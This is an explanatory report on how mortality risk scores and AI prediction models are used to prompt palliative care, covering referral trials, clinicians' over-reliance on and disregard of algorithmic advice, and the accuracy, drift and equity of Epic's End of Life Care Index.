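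Health records also contain little of the relevant information. Tennessee Oncology's algorithm had no patient-reported data except screening for depression and distress, and Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed patients with severe symptoms or overburdened families.

A model like Mayo's, which predicts consultations, avoids both problems because consultations are recorded and reflect need more closely than death does. But a model trained on past consultations also learns the habits of the doctors who requested them. If those doctors referred patients late because they were too optimistic, the model will tend to flag similar patients equally late. It could help find patients whom busy doctors overlook, but it is poorly suited to correcting a bias that the whole profession shares.

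A mortality score can also fail as a trigger for referral when nearly every patient is gravely ill. *Exploring the Utility of the Modified Hospitalized‐Patient One‐Year Mortality Risk Score* (Ghoshal, Prince and colleagues, 2024) applied a score based on nine facts about an admission, such as age and arrival by ambulance, to 182 patients at a Toronto cancer hospital. With the threshold set at the group's median, a 27% risk of death within a year, 29.7% of the flagged patients and 39.8% of the others survived the year. About 60% of the unflagged patients died, although the score had put their risk below 27%. The palliative care team was already seeing 58% of the flagged patients and half of the others, so the score would have been little help in deciding whom to refer.

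### Milan: measuring need without a default

In Massa, Zecca and colleagues (2026), *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care*, oncologists at a cancer centre in Milan completed a 14-item digital form at each visit to assess the patient's need for palliative care. The form covered symptoms and distress, which a nurse had asked the patient about beforehand, as well as prognosis, the patient's preferences and the complexity of the case. It set no threshold and made no recommendation, so the referral decision was left to the oncologist.

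The researchers compared 190 patients enrolled before the form was introduced with 190 enrolled afterwards. Oncologists referred 20% of the first group and 21% of the second within 24 weeks. Neither quality of life nor satisfaction with care improved. The oncologists completed the form at 83% of eligible visits, so low use of the form can't explain the result.

| Setting | What identified the patient | What followed | Effect on palliative care |
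|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee clinics | Points for signs of need | Referral unless the clinician objected | Visits rose from 8.3% to 43.9% |
| Courtright's hospitals | Age and diagnosis | Consultation unless the doctor cancelled it | Consultations rose from 16.6% to 43.9% |
| Mayo hospitals | Learned prediction of need for a consultation | Specialist review and recommendation | Consultations 1.44 times the usual rate |
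| Milan clinics | Form on symptoms, prognosis and complexity | Oncologist decided as before | Referrals 20% before, 21% after |

The comparison suggests that the steps taken after a patient is flagged matter more than how the system chooses patients, but only tentatively, because the settings differed in many ways. Milan's oncologists already worked closely with a palliative care clinic and referred more than twice as many patients as doctors did in Tennessee's usual care group, which left less room for improvement. The Milan study was also not randomised, and its second group of patients was fitter at the start.

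The form may still have changed which patients the oncologists referred. Among patients with breast or prostate cancer, who tend to live longer, referrals rose from 6% to 30%. Among those with the poorest prognoses, such as pancreatic cancer, they fell from 28% to 20%, although chance could explain that fall. Massa and colleagues think oncologists had previously relied on the diagnosis and had begun to consider each patient's needs. The subgroups were small, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had no independent measure of whether the new referrals were more appropriate.

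If their interpretation is right, a better measure of need can move referrals away from the patients closest to death. That would be a reasonable use of palliative care, but it would not help patients whose doctors overestimate how long they have left.

### The cost in specialist time

Parikh and colleagues estimate that the default gave the network only about 100 more palliative care patients than usual during the trial. At about three visits each, they would need roughly 300 more specialist appointments. The nurse also had to offer visits to 265 patients, about two and a half for every extra patient who saw palliative care, and research staff had to check the charts. The workload stayed manageable partly because the trial covered only two groups of cancers and all 15 clinics already had access to a palliative care specialist, in person or by video.

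Many hospitals lack that access. *Building a presence* (Mui, Holdsworth and colleagues, 2026) followed six California health systems that had received grants to expand palliative care. Two community hospitals struggled to hire and keep palliative care doctors for new outpatient services. In 2021, one reached seven patients against a target of 100 a year, and the other reached 31 against a target of 173. The first hired a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor, but doctors were less willing to refer patients to a nurse, and the hospital suspended the service. The pandemic also disrupted all six programmes.

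Three larger systems in the study used algorithms to search health records for suitable patients. The algorithms made referrals steadier but flagged many patients who declined the service or whom staff judged unsuitable after reading the chart. Staff still had to persuade the patients' doctors. One programme asked doctors to review its lists and described that step as the hardest part.

A mistaken default referral uses up a phone call and perhaps an appointment that another patient needed, whereas a doctor can ignore a mistaken reminder in seconds. Tennessee Oncology's chart check reduced that waste but took staff time every week. Ghoshal and colleagues warn that a risk threshold set too low could flag more patients than a palliative care team can support.

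One way to save specialist time is to start with few visits and add more when a patient's condition calls for them. Massa and colleagues cite a trial in which this stepped approach was no worse for quality of life than monthly visits and used fewer specialist appointments. Another is to have the treating team provide basic palliative care. A guide from the American College of Surgeons notes that specialists cannot meet all the needs of surgical patients, and that some studies favour using patients' needs to prompt the treating team to act.

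When appointments are scarce, a mortality risk score may be more useful for deciding how soon to see a patient than for deciding whether to refer them. Someone with severe symptoms and two years to live can wait three weeks for an appointment if their oncologist helps in the meantime, but someone likely to die within a month can't. Tennessee's coordinators used the need score to decide how soon to see patients, although nobody designed it to estimate how long they had left. Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* reports that Parikh and colleagues plan to add machine learning and more detailed health record data to their system, so they will have to choose whether to train it to predict death, past referrals or some measure of need.

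## The University College London experiment: over-reliance on a score and automation bias

A risk score can improve one doctor's estimate and worsen another's, depending on how accurate the score is and how far the doctor adjusts the estimate toward it. Researchers at University College London measured how far palliative care staff shifted their estimates toward advice and compared the influence of an algorithm with that of a colleague.

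In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (2022), Bruun, White and colleagues asked 283 palliative care clinicians, nearly all of them in Britain, to read summaries of five real patients with advanced cancer. For each patient, the clinicians estimated the chance of surviving two weeks, received another percentage as advice, and then gave a final estimate. The advice always came from PiPS-B14, the British bedside score's equation for 14-day survival. But the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the clinicians that it came from the algorithm and the other half that it came from a clinician. In the second group, doctors thought the advice came from a nurse, and everyone else thought it came from a doctor.

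Bruun and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, a standard psychological measure of how far a person moves toward advice. If *i* is the first estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate, the weight is (*f* − *i*)/(*a* − *i*). A clinician who starts at 60%, receives advice of 80% and settles on 70% has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The researchers capped the weight at 1 and left out cases in which the first estimate already equalled the advice.

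| | Advice "from the algorithm" | Advice "from a clinician" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 141 | 142 |
| Average first estimate | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Average final estimate | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Average weight of advice | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Weight among doctors | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Weight among nurses | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Weight among other staff | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Clinicians gave more weight to identical advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it (difference 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18). Doctors and nurses showed the same gap, so doctors discounting nurses' advice does not fully explain it. The researchers had told the algorithm group that the tool was as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction, which gave these clinicians no reason to prefer it to a colleague. But the researchers describe no similar assurance about the colleague, so the assurance may explain some of the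 gap.

The label made little difference. Estimates rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points in the algorithm group and 3.9 in the other, and both groups ended with the same average estimate. Years in health care made no clear difference to the weight clinicians gave the advice, although those with no more than five years in palliative care gave it somewhat more weight (0.43) than those with longer experience (about 0.35).

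### Which way the scale runs

The clinicians' first estimates averaged 64.9%, and the advice averaged 76%. The advice was more optimistic than the clinicians' estimates if these figures are chances of survival, but more pessimistic if they are chances of death.

Bruun and colleagues define 0% as certain death and 100% as certain survival, but one sentence in their methods describes the advice as a probability of death. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the trial's registration record, University College London's *ADJUST*, specifies the probability that the patient will survive. Clinicians' estimates also rose toward the advice, as expected if everyone was using the survival scale.

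The experiment therefore didn't test whether clinicians accept a correction to overoptimism, because on average it moved their estimates toward longer survival. Some clinicians may find it easier to accept better news than worse, and PiPS-B14 had slightly overestimated survival in the PiPS2 study. With only five patients, the experiment also couldn't show whether the final estimates were more accurate than the first ones.

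### How much weight is right?

The clinicians gave the tool a weight of 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 that was justified if they believed what the researchers had told them. When two estimates are equally accurate and neither tends to be too high or too low, their simple average has the smallest typical error.

A doctor's estimate and a score should be weighted by their accuracy. If the doctor's typical error is *D*, the score's is *S*, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the score is *D*²/(*D*² + *S*²). A score whose typical error is half the doctor's should get a weight of 0.8, and one whose typical error is twice the doctor's should get 0.2. A clinician who gives every score a weight of 0.44 therefore relies too little on the first score and too much on the second.

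Clinicians in the algorithm group also varied widely around the average. The standard deviation was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many must have ignored the advice or come close to adopting it.

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to live 12 months and a score predicts 6. If the doctor gives the score a weight of 0.44, the new estimate is 12 + 0.44 × (6 − 12), or about 9.4 months. If the patient lives 6 months, the doctor's error shrinks from 6 months to 3.4, but if the patient lives 14 months, it grows from 2 months to 4.6. Bruun and colleagues measured probabilities over two weeks, though, and clinicians might treat estimates in months differently.

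A single patient's survival can't show whether the doctor was right to lower the estimate from 12 months to 9.4. The new estimate is closer than the old one if the patient lives less than about 10.7 months, the midpoint between the two. Suppose survival follows the exponential curve that fitted the Sydney patients. If the score was right that half of similar patients live less than 6 months, about 29% would still live past 10.7 months, and the doctor would seem to have been wrong to lower the estimate. If the true median was the doctor's original 12 months, about 46% would die before 10.7 months, and the doctor would seem to have been right to lower the estimate even though the score was wrong.

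A correct score also has less effect when doctors only partly trust it. A doctor who lowered an estimate only to 9.4 months would not certify the patient for hospice, because Medicare's limit is six months.

### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following a score when one's own judgement or other evidence is better. The doctor in the example over-relied on the score if they had good grounds for expecting 12 months, such as a new scan that showed the tumour shrinking and was not yet included in the score's data. Without such grounds, moving toward the score was reasonable even if the patient lived 14 months.

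Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's output over contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence (AI) and clinical reasoning. It produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

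Suppose a score gives a woman with lymphoma a 60% risk of dying within 180 days because an infection has upset her blood results. Her doctor knows the infection is clearing but stops her chemotherapy because of the score. That is an error of commission. If she then dies of the untreated lymphoma, her death will make the score look right.

A man with lung cancer might stop eating and spend most of the day in bed, yet score only 6% because he has had no recent blood tests. His doctor has noticed the decline but, seeing no flag, puts off talking about hospice until the patient is days from death. This error of omission is the more likely error for an overoptimistic doctor, because a missing flag fits what the doctor already hopes. Such cases may not be rare, since Penn's score missed 44% of the patients who died during the trial's follow-up.

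The University College London experiment can't show how often either error happens, because its advice was not deliberately wrong. Other researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

These experiments concern diagnosis, not survival. The best known is the 2023 University of Michigan vignette study mentioned earlier, led by Sarah Jabbour. Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* how 457 hospital clinicians worked out why patients were short of breath, with or without predictions from an AI model. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

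Clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. So a hospital would need to be about 80% sure that its model was the accurate kind to expect any gain in average accuracy.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such answers critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six answers. These physicians had a diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original answers. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

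The effect on the cases with deliberate errors was probably about twice as large, since the other three answers were sound. It occurred even though consulting ChatGPT was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians used it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

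In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and they were much harder to sway. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI support. But 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

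These results could overstate the danger in practice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the answer. The Michigan, Pakistani and mammogram experiments used clinicians and realistic tasks, but the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient could come to harm.

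Automation bias could be stronger or weaker in prognosis than in diagnosis. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia can look at the X-ray again, but nobody can check a six-month prediction on the day it is made. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a computer more when its output is harder to check, and the 2025 survey suggests that the difficulty of predicting future events also increases the bias. The bias could be weaker because a mortality score gives a probability, which seems less conclusive than a named disease, and because many doctors are used to disregarding statistics about groups.

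The experiments on prognosis don't settle whether doctors rely too much on a score, because none of them gave doctors deliberately wrong predictions. The lung cancer vignettes used advice that was right by design, and the Johns Hopkins pilot used a real model's output. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction* describes a randomised trial in which anaesthesia clinicians estimated surgical patients' risk of death within 30 days, either with or without a model's predictions. That design can measure a model's average benefit, but not what happens when it is wrong.

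### When doctors ignore a correct score

Doctors can also rely on a score too little, which researchers call disuse. The University College London clinicians showed a mild form of it: even the group that trusted the advice more moved less than halfway from their first estimate toward it. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, residents thought AI survival estimates could help patients with serious illness, but wanted to take them with a "grain of salt".

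With real patients, risk scores have more often had no effect. In REVEAL-HF, a trial summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1 year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure*, some clinicians received an estimate of each patient's risk of death within a year. Their patients were no more likely than others to get heart failure drugs, an implanted defibrillator or a palliative care referral, and deaths within a year did not differ between the groups.

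The Dutch emergency department trial shows more clearly how doctors responded to unexpected scores. According to ReachMD, the score was about what doctors had expected for 46.8% of patients, higher for 26.6% and lower for 24.6%. Although about half of the scores were unexpected, almost no treatment plans changed. Doctors may have ignored the score, or believed it and concluded that the patient needed the same treatment anyway.

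*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems, reports in its summary of research on people that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Mortality scores are especially prone to this problem because doctors keep seeing the flagged patients who survive, but not the patients who died without being flagged. A patient with a 40% risk of dying within a year looks like an error when they come to the clinic a year later, although six in ten such patients would survive if the score were well calibrated.

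An overoptimistic doctor who ignores a correct score keeps an existing error, while one who trusts a wrong score makes a new error. It is too early to say which is the bigger problem for mortality scores, because the evidence that doctors ignore scores comes from real care, while the evidence for automation bias comes from written cases and test images.

### Remedies

One remedy is to make doctors commit to their own estimate before they see the score. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and it takes each doctor only a few seconds. It would also leave a record of doctors' estimates, which the Penn and Tennessee trials lacked.

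Making a judgement before seeing the AI's does not fully protect against automation bias. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave an estimate first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, participants also decided before they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, and students' accuracy by 9.6, while correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4.

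Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the clinician may matter little for average performance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI system on diagnoses in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order, but clinicians and the AI together did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

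Explanations of a model's output help less than their popularity suggests. Half of the clinicians in the 2023 Michigan experiment also saw a heatmap of the areas on the X-ray that had influenced the model. Even when the heatmap highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, it did not stop the biased model from misleading clinicians.

Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with AI advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt a correct answer (77% versus 34%), but those who had been right were much less likely to resist a wrong one (35% versus 92%).

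The form of an explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on an experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning helped most, while a list of possible diagnoses raised the risk of following wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make the output easy to check, which probably explains such differences. If a mortality score lists its main inputs, a doctor can notice that a low albumin level dates from before an operation, but can't use the list to check whether 40% is the right risk for a patient with those inputs.

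Warning doctors about doubtful advice looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the Pakistani design with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cues helped. For mortality scores, a second model might also falsely reassure doctors, because models that use the same health record lack the same information.

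A hospital could go further and hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tried this with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of respiratory failure. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the conditions for which the message would appear:

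| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failure to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment for a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the missed conditions. Every clinician in that group had confirmed beforehand that the message was not an opinion, yet some may still have taken it to mean that the condition was absent. Clinicians who had used AI tools at work seemed to avoid this problem, but they were also more often physicians. Withholding a mortality score when the prediction is uncertain could have the same effect, since an optimistic doctor may take the missing score as a good sign.

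Some systems ask doctors to explain why they override the computer, as Tennessee Oncology's did for clinicians who stopped a referral. The reasons help a hospital find patients for whom its score works badly. For instance, Saleska and colleagues found that doctors disagreed with mortality alerts more often for some diagnoses, including COVID-19. None of the experiments above tested whether giving reasons improves a doctor's judgement. If doctors have to justify disagreeing but can agree with one click, the rule could encourage over-reliance, so it would be fairer to ask for a reason either way.

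### Do conversations make errors cheaper?

A hospital can also reduce the damage from a wrong score by restricting what doctors use it for. The hospice threshold formula of Tsalatsanis and colleagues, 1/(1 + *a*/*b*), applies to other decisions if *a* is the harm of failing to act when a patient is dying and *b* is the harm of acting when the patient is not. If missing a needed conversation is nine times as bad as having one too early, the threshold is 10%, the floor that Penn used for its list. If stopping a useful treatment is nine times as bad as continuing a useless one, the threshold is 90%, which few patients reach. A score may therefore be accurate enough to prompt a conversation but not to guide treatment.

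An unnecessary conversation can still do harm, particularly to patients who would rather not know their prognosis. But the doctor can ask whether a patient wants to know, and stop if they don't. A patient can't get back months of treatment that a doctor withheld because of a wrong score.

Using a score only to prompt conversations reduces the harm from errors of commission but not from errors of omission. When the score misses a dying patient, the doctor gets no reminder, and the harm is the same as if the hospital had used the score for something more drastic. The Penn trial is somewhat reassuring because conversations with unflagged patients also became more common, which suggests doctors did not treat the absence of a flag as a reason to say nothing. Even so, only 3% of those patients' visits led to a recorded conversation.

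A score is also hard to confine to one use. An oncologist who sees a patient on a list of those at highest risk may lower their estimate of survival, and may remember it a week later when deciding whether to offer another round of chemotherapy. Penn's list apparently left out the probabilities, which gives doctors less to carry over into other decisions. But the lung cancer vignettes suggest that doctors need an actual figure to correct their estimates, so a hospital that hides the number to prevent over-reliance also gives up most of the score's power to reduce their optimism.

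## The Epic End of Life Care Index: how far a score in routine use can be trusted

How much a doctor should rely on a risk score depends on how accurate it is for that doctor's patients. Researchers at Penn and City of Hope could check this because they had built scores from their own patients' records. Many hospitals instead use a score that comes with their record software. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the inpatient record market, offers the End of Life Care Index, which is meant to predict death within a year for any adult.

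Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, describe the Epic End of Life Care Index as a logistic regression that uses demographic details, laboratory results, other illnesses and medication. Epic gives its customers a fuller description but does not publish the complete list of inputs. Scores run from 0 to 100. Epic calls a score of 15 or more medium risk, a cutoff meant to catch about half of the deaths, and 45 or more high risk, a cutoff meant to select a group in which a quarter of patients will die within a year.

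Epic warns in its description of the index that the score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 45 does not mean a 45% risk of death within a year. A doctor who read it as a percentage would often be too pessimistic. In Gensheimer and colleagues' study of Stanford cancer patients, the median score was 31, but 23% of the patients died within a year.

Nobody has published a count of the hospitals that use the index. At Stanford, clinicians can add it as a column to their patient lists. One attraction is that it covers more patients. According to *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Stanford's own hospital model runs only for current inpatients, whereas Epic's index runs for everyone who receives care in the health system. The purpose can also vary. In *Three New Epic Tools to Support Length of Stay Improvements*, Filadora, Snyder and Donaldson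 (2026) told doctors at a Buffalo hospital group to expect an Epic "Life Index", possibly the same score, as part of a programme on how long patients stay in hospital.

### What a high score means in different patients

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.90 for the index at three test sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three independent tests and got 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.83). The three patient groups differed so much that the pooled figure describes none of them well.

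| Patients | Died within a year | AUROC | Died, among those scoring 45 or more | A high score multiplies the odds of death by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's general adult population | 1.5% | 0.89 to 0.90 | 25% | about 22 |
| 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, south-eastern US | 2.7% | 0.82 | 22% | 11.5 |
| 1,283 Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer | 23% | 0.73 | 38% | 2.1 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the share of survivors whom the score wrongly flags. Multiplying the odds of death in the whole group by this ratio gives the odds for a patient with a high score. In Epic's population the odds were 1.5 to 98.5, or 0.015. A ratio of 22 raises them to 0.33, which is a 25% risk of death.

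A high score added the least information in the Stanford group, although the index looks most useful there because 38% of high scorers died. The odds of death in this group were already 0.30 before scoring, and a high score only doubled them. If the likelihood ratio had stayed at 22, about 87% of the high scorers would have died.

Much of a general score's accuracy comes from separating sick people from healthy ones. When everyone has metastatic cancer, its accuracy depends on finer differences between patients, which its data may not include. In the third independent test, which covered 871 hospital patients with cancer, the index had an AUROC of only 0.71. The test was slightly unfair because, as Liu notes in *EMR tools only moderately accurate at predicting 6 month mortality*, it measured death within six months, and Epic designed the index for a year.

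High scores were also rare among the older adults. Of every 1,000, 27 died within a year. A cutoff of 45 would have flagged about 28 people, including six of those who died. Lowering the cutoff to 15 would have flagged about 130 people, including 15 of those who died.

### The comparison with a cancer model

Gensheimer and colleagues followed 1,399 people who attended Stanford's cancer clinics in 2021 and 2022. They compared Epic's index with a later version of the Stanford model that had been tested against radiation oncologists. Stanford's team had trained this version on about 12,300 patients with metastatic cancer, using 4,279 inputs that included phrases from clinicians' notes. Its AUROC for death within a year was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.85), compared with 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76) for Epic's index.

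Epic's index rated 484 patients as high risk, and 186 of them died within the year. Another 111 died among the 799 patients it rated lower. The researchers then set the Stanford model's threshold so that it also flagged 484 patients, and they report that 65% of those died. That can't be right, because 65% of 484 is 315 and only 297 patients died in the whole group. The sensitivity and specificity they report for the same threshold imply about 223 deaths, or 46%. On that figure, the Stanford model flagged about 37 more of the patients who died than Epic's index did, but still missed a quarter of the deaths.

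The comparison also favored the Stanford model because its developers ran the test on patients from the health system where they had trained it. They say the model would not work well elsewhere. The comparison shows what a hospital might gain by building its own model, if it has the staff to build and maintain one.

An earlier Stanford test is more worrying on the question of overoptimism. For 150 hospital patients with cancer, the researchers compared the index with an oncologist's answer to the surprise question, which asks whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died within a year. The index flagged only 28% of the patients whose death would not have surprised the oncologist. The oncologist agreed with 88% of the index's flags. The researchers did not count deaths, so the test can't show whether the index or the oncologist was right, and doctors often flag patients who go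 on to survive. But for most of the patients the oncologist flagged, a doctor who consulted the index would have seen a more hopeful prognosis than the oncologist's.

### What the record leaves out

A computed score treats identical records identically, but it can still be wrong if the records are wrong. Epic left cancer stage out of the index because hospitals do not reliably store it in a form a computer can use. Stage couldn't have helped to rank the Stanford patients, who all had metastatic disease, but without it the index may underestimate their risk of death as a group.

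Records are also thinner for people who seldom see a doctor, so a model may rate a man as healthy because he has no recorded diagnoses and has had no blood tests for two years. IMPACT Collaboratory's *Career Development Awardee Frechman explores Epic End of Life Care Index* (2025) reports that, in the study of older adults, the index performed best for the oldest and for those with more contact with the health system. City of Hope's model had a related problem because the community clinics rarely ordered the laboratory tests the model relied on.

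Unrecorded deaths distort both the training and the testing of a mortality score. If a patient dies at home and nobody tells the hospital, the training data count that patient as a survivor, and the model learns to underestimate the risk for similar patients. Missing deaths in the test data make an accurate model look too pessimistic, because some patients who died as predicted are counted as survivors. Hospitals supplied the death records Epic used to train its index, and it is unclear whether the hospitals checked them against a national register.

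The Stanford test gives an idea of how much missing patients can affect the results. Researchers lost track of 116 of the 1,399 patients within a year and left them out of the main analysis. Counting them as alive lowered the death rate among patients the Stanford model flagged to 40%, from the 46% implied by the main results. The true rate depends on how many of the 116 had died. Including them also raised the median Epic score slightly, from 31 to 32, which fits the researchers' concern that sicker patients are more likely to disappear from the record.

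### New treatments and drift

A score reflects the treatments available when it was developed. The revised Tokuhashi score, which surgeons use to decide whether to operate on cancer in the spine, dates from 2005, before many of today's cancer drugs. Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues (2026), in *Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression*, tested it on 100 patients referred to a Nottingham spinal centre between 2020 and 2022. Of the 31 who lived more than a year, surgeons using the score put six in the right band and expected 12 to die within six months. The referring oncologists got 23 of the 31 right, partly because they predicted long survival often, expecting 40 patients to live more than a year. They may also have known which drugs a patient could still try.

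An old score is therefore likely to underestimate survival for patients who can have newer treatment, whereas doctors usually overestimate it. An oncologist who dismisses a grim score because of a new drug may be using good judgement.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* lists new treatments, changes in the patients and changes in preventive care among the reasons a model's accuracy drifts over time. Penn's gradient-boosting model understated risk in patients from 2016 and overstated risks above about 10% in patients from 2019. It ranked patients by risk well throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed these errors.

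*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a score for US veterans, distinguishes slow changes in practice from sudden shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic. When a shock keeps patients away from clinics, their latest blood results are months old or missing, and a model that depends on those results may overlook their decline.

One model for a common type of lung cancer, described in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, stayed calibrated across the pandemic years without any adjustment. Its AUROC on later patients was 0.84. Within a year, 1.9% of patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk died, compared with 81.8% in the highest tenth. The model used only facts available at diagnosis. It may have stayed calibrated because these facts don't depend on how often a patient visits afterwards,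 but they also can't reflect a later decline.

### Whose deaths a score misses

*Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (Teeple, Chivers and colleagues, 2023) examined a model that three hospitals in one health system had developed to trigger palliative care consultations. The researchers applied it to 41,327 patients admitted in 2017. Among patients who died within six months, the share the model missed was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for non-Hispanic White patients (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.8). Among survivors, the share it wrongly flagged was 6.0 points lower for Black patients. The pattern was similar for patients who were Hispanic, younger, covered by Medicaid or living in poorer areas.

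Yet the model's discrimination and calibration did not differ consistently between the groups. An invented example shows how that can happen. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, a perfectly calibrated score gives everyone either a 40% or a 5% risk, and the hospital flags those at 40%. The first group has 200 patients at 40%, and the second, which is younger, has 100:

| | Older group | Younger group |
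|---|---|---|
| Deaths among flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| Deaths among unflagged patients | 40 | 45 |
| Share of deaths missed | 33% | 53% |

Even with every probability right, the score misses most of the deaths in the younger group, because more of them happen to people whose individual risk was low. Teeple and colleagues think age may explain much of their result, since age weighed heavily in the model and the Black patients were younger on average. Recalibrating the model would not help. Lowering the threshold would, but it would also produce more false flags.

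These misses matter more because doctors may make the same ones. Gramling and colleagues found that palliative care clinicians also overestimated survival more often for Black and Latino patients. A score that flags fewer of the dying patients in those groups would do the least to correct doctors' estimates for the patients whose survival they most often overestimate.

The Stanford data are too limited to show whether Epic's index has the same weakness. Its AUROC was 0.75 for both Black and White patients, but the sample included only 32 Black patients, and the confidence interval for them ran from 0.57 to 0.94. The clearest difference was by age, with an AUROC of 0.81 for patients up to 60 and 0.70 for those over 72.

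Past care also affects a model's predictions through its inputs. Gensheimer and colleagues found that a billing code for advance care planning was among the five factors that most shortened the Stanford model's survival predictions for 406 of the 1,399 patients. A code for a palliative care visit was among them for 80. Doctors tend to have these conversations when they already think a patient is dying, so the predictions partly reflected what doctors had noticed. If a doctor had noticed nothing, the code would be missing and the predicted survival longer. Such a model may therefore help least with the patients an overoptimistic doctor has overlooked. Outsiders can't check whether Epic's index uses inputs of this kind.

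### Epic's simulated patient histories

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model that Epic has since built, trained on the records of 172 million patients. The model learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis, test result or prescription, from the events before it. To estimate a patient's risk of death, the researchers had it generate 60 possible continuations of the record and calculated the share that included a death.

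| Patients | Period | AUROC for recorded death |
|---|---|---|
| Entering hospice | 3 to 30 days | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Entering hospital | 7 to 30 days | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Leaving an outpatient visit | 1 year | 0.92 |

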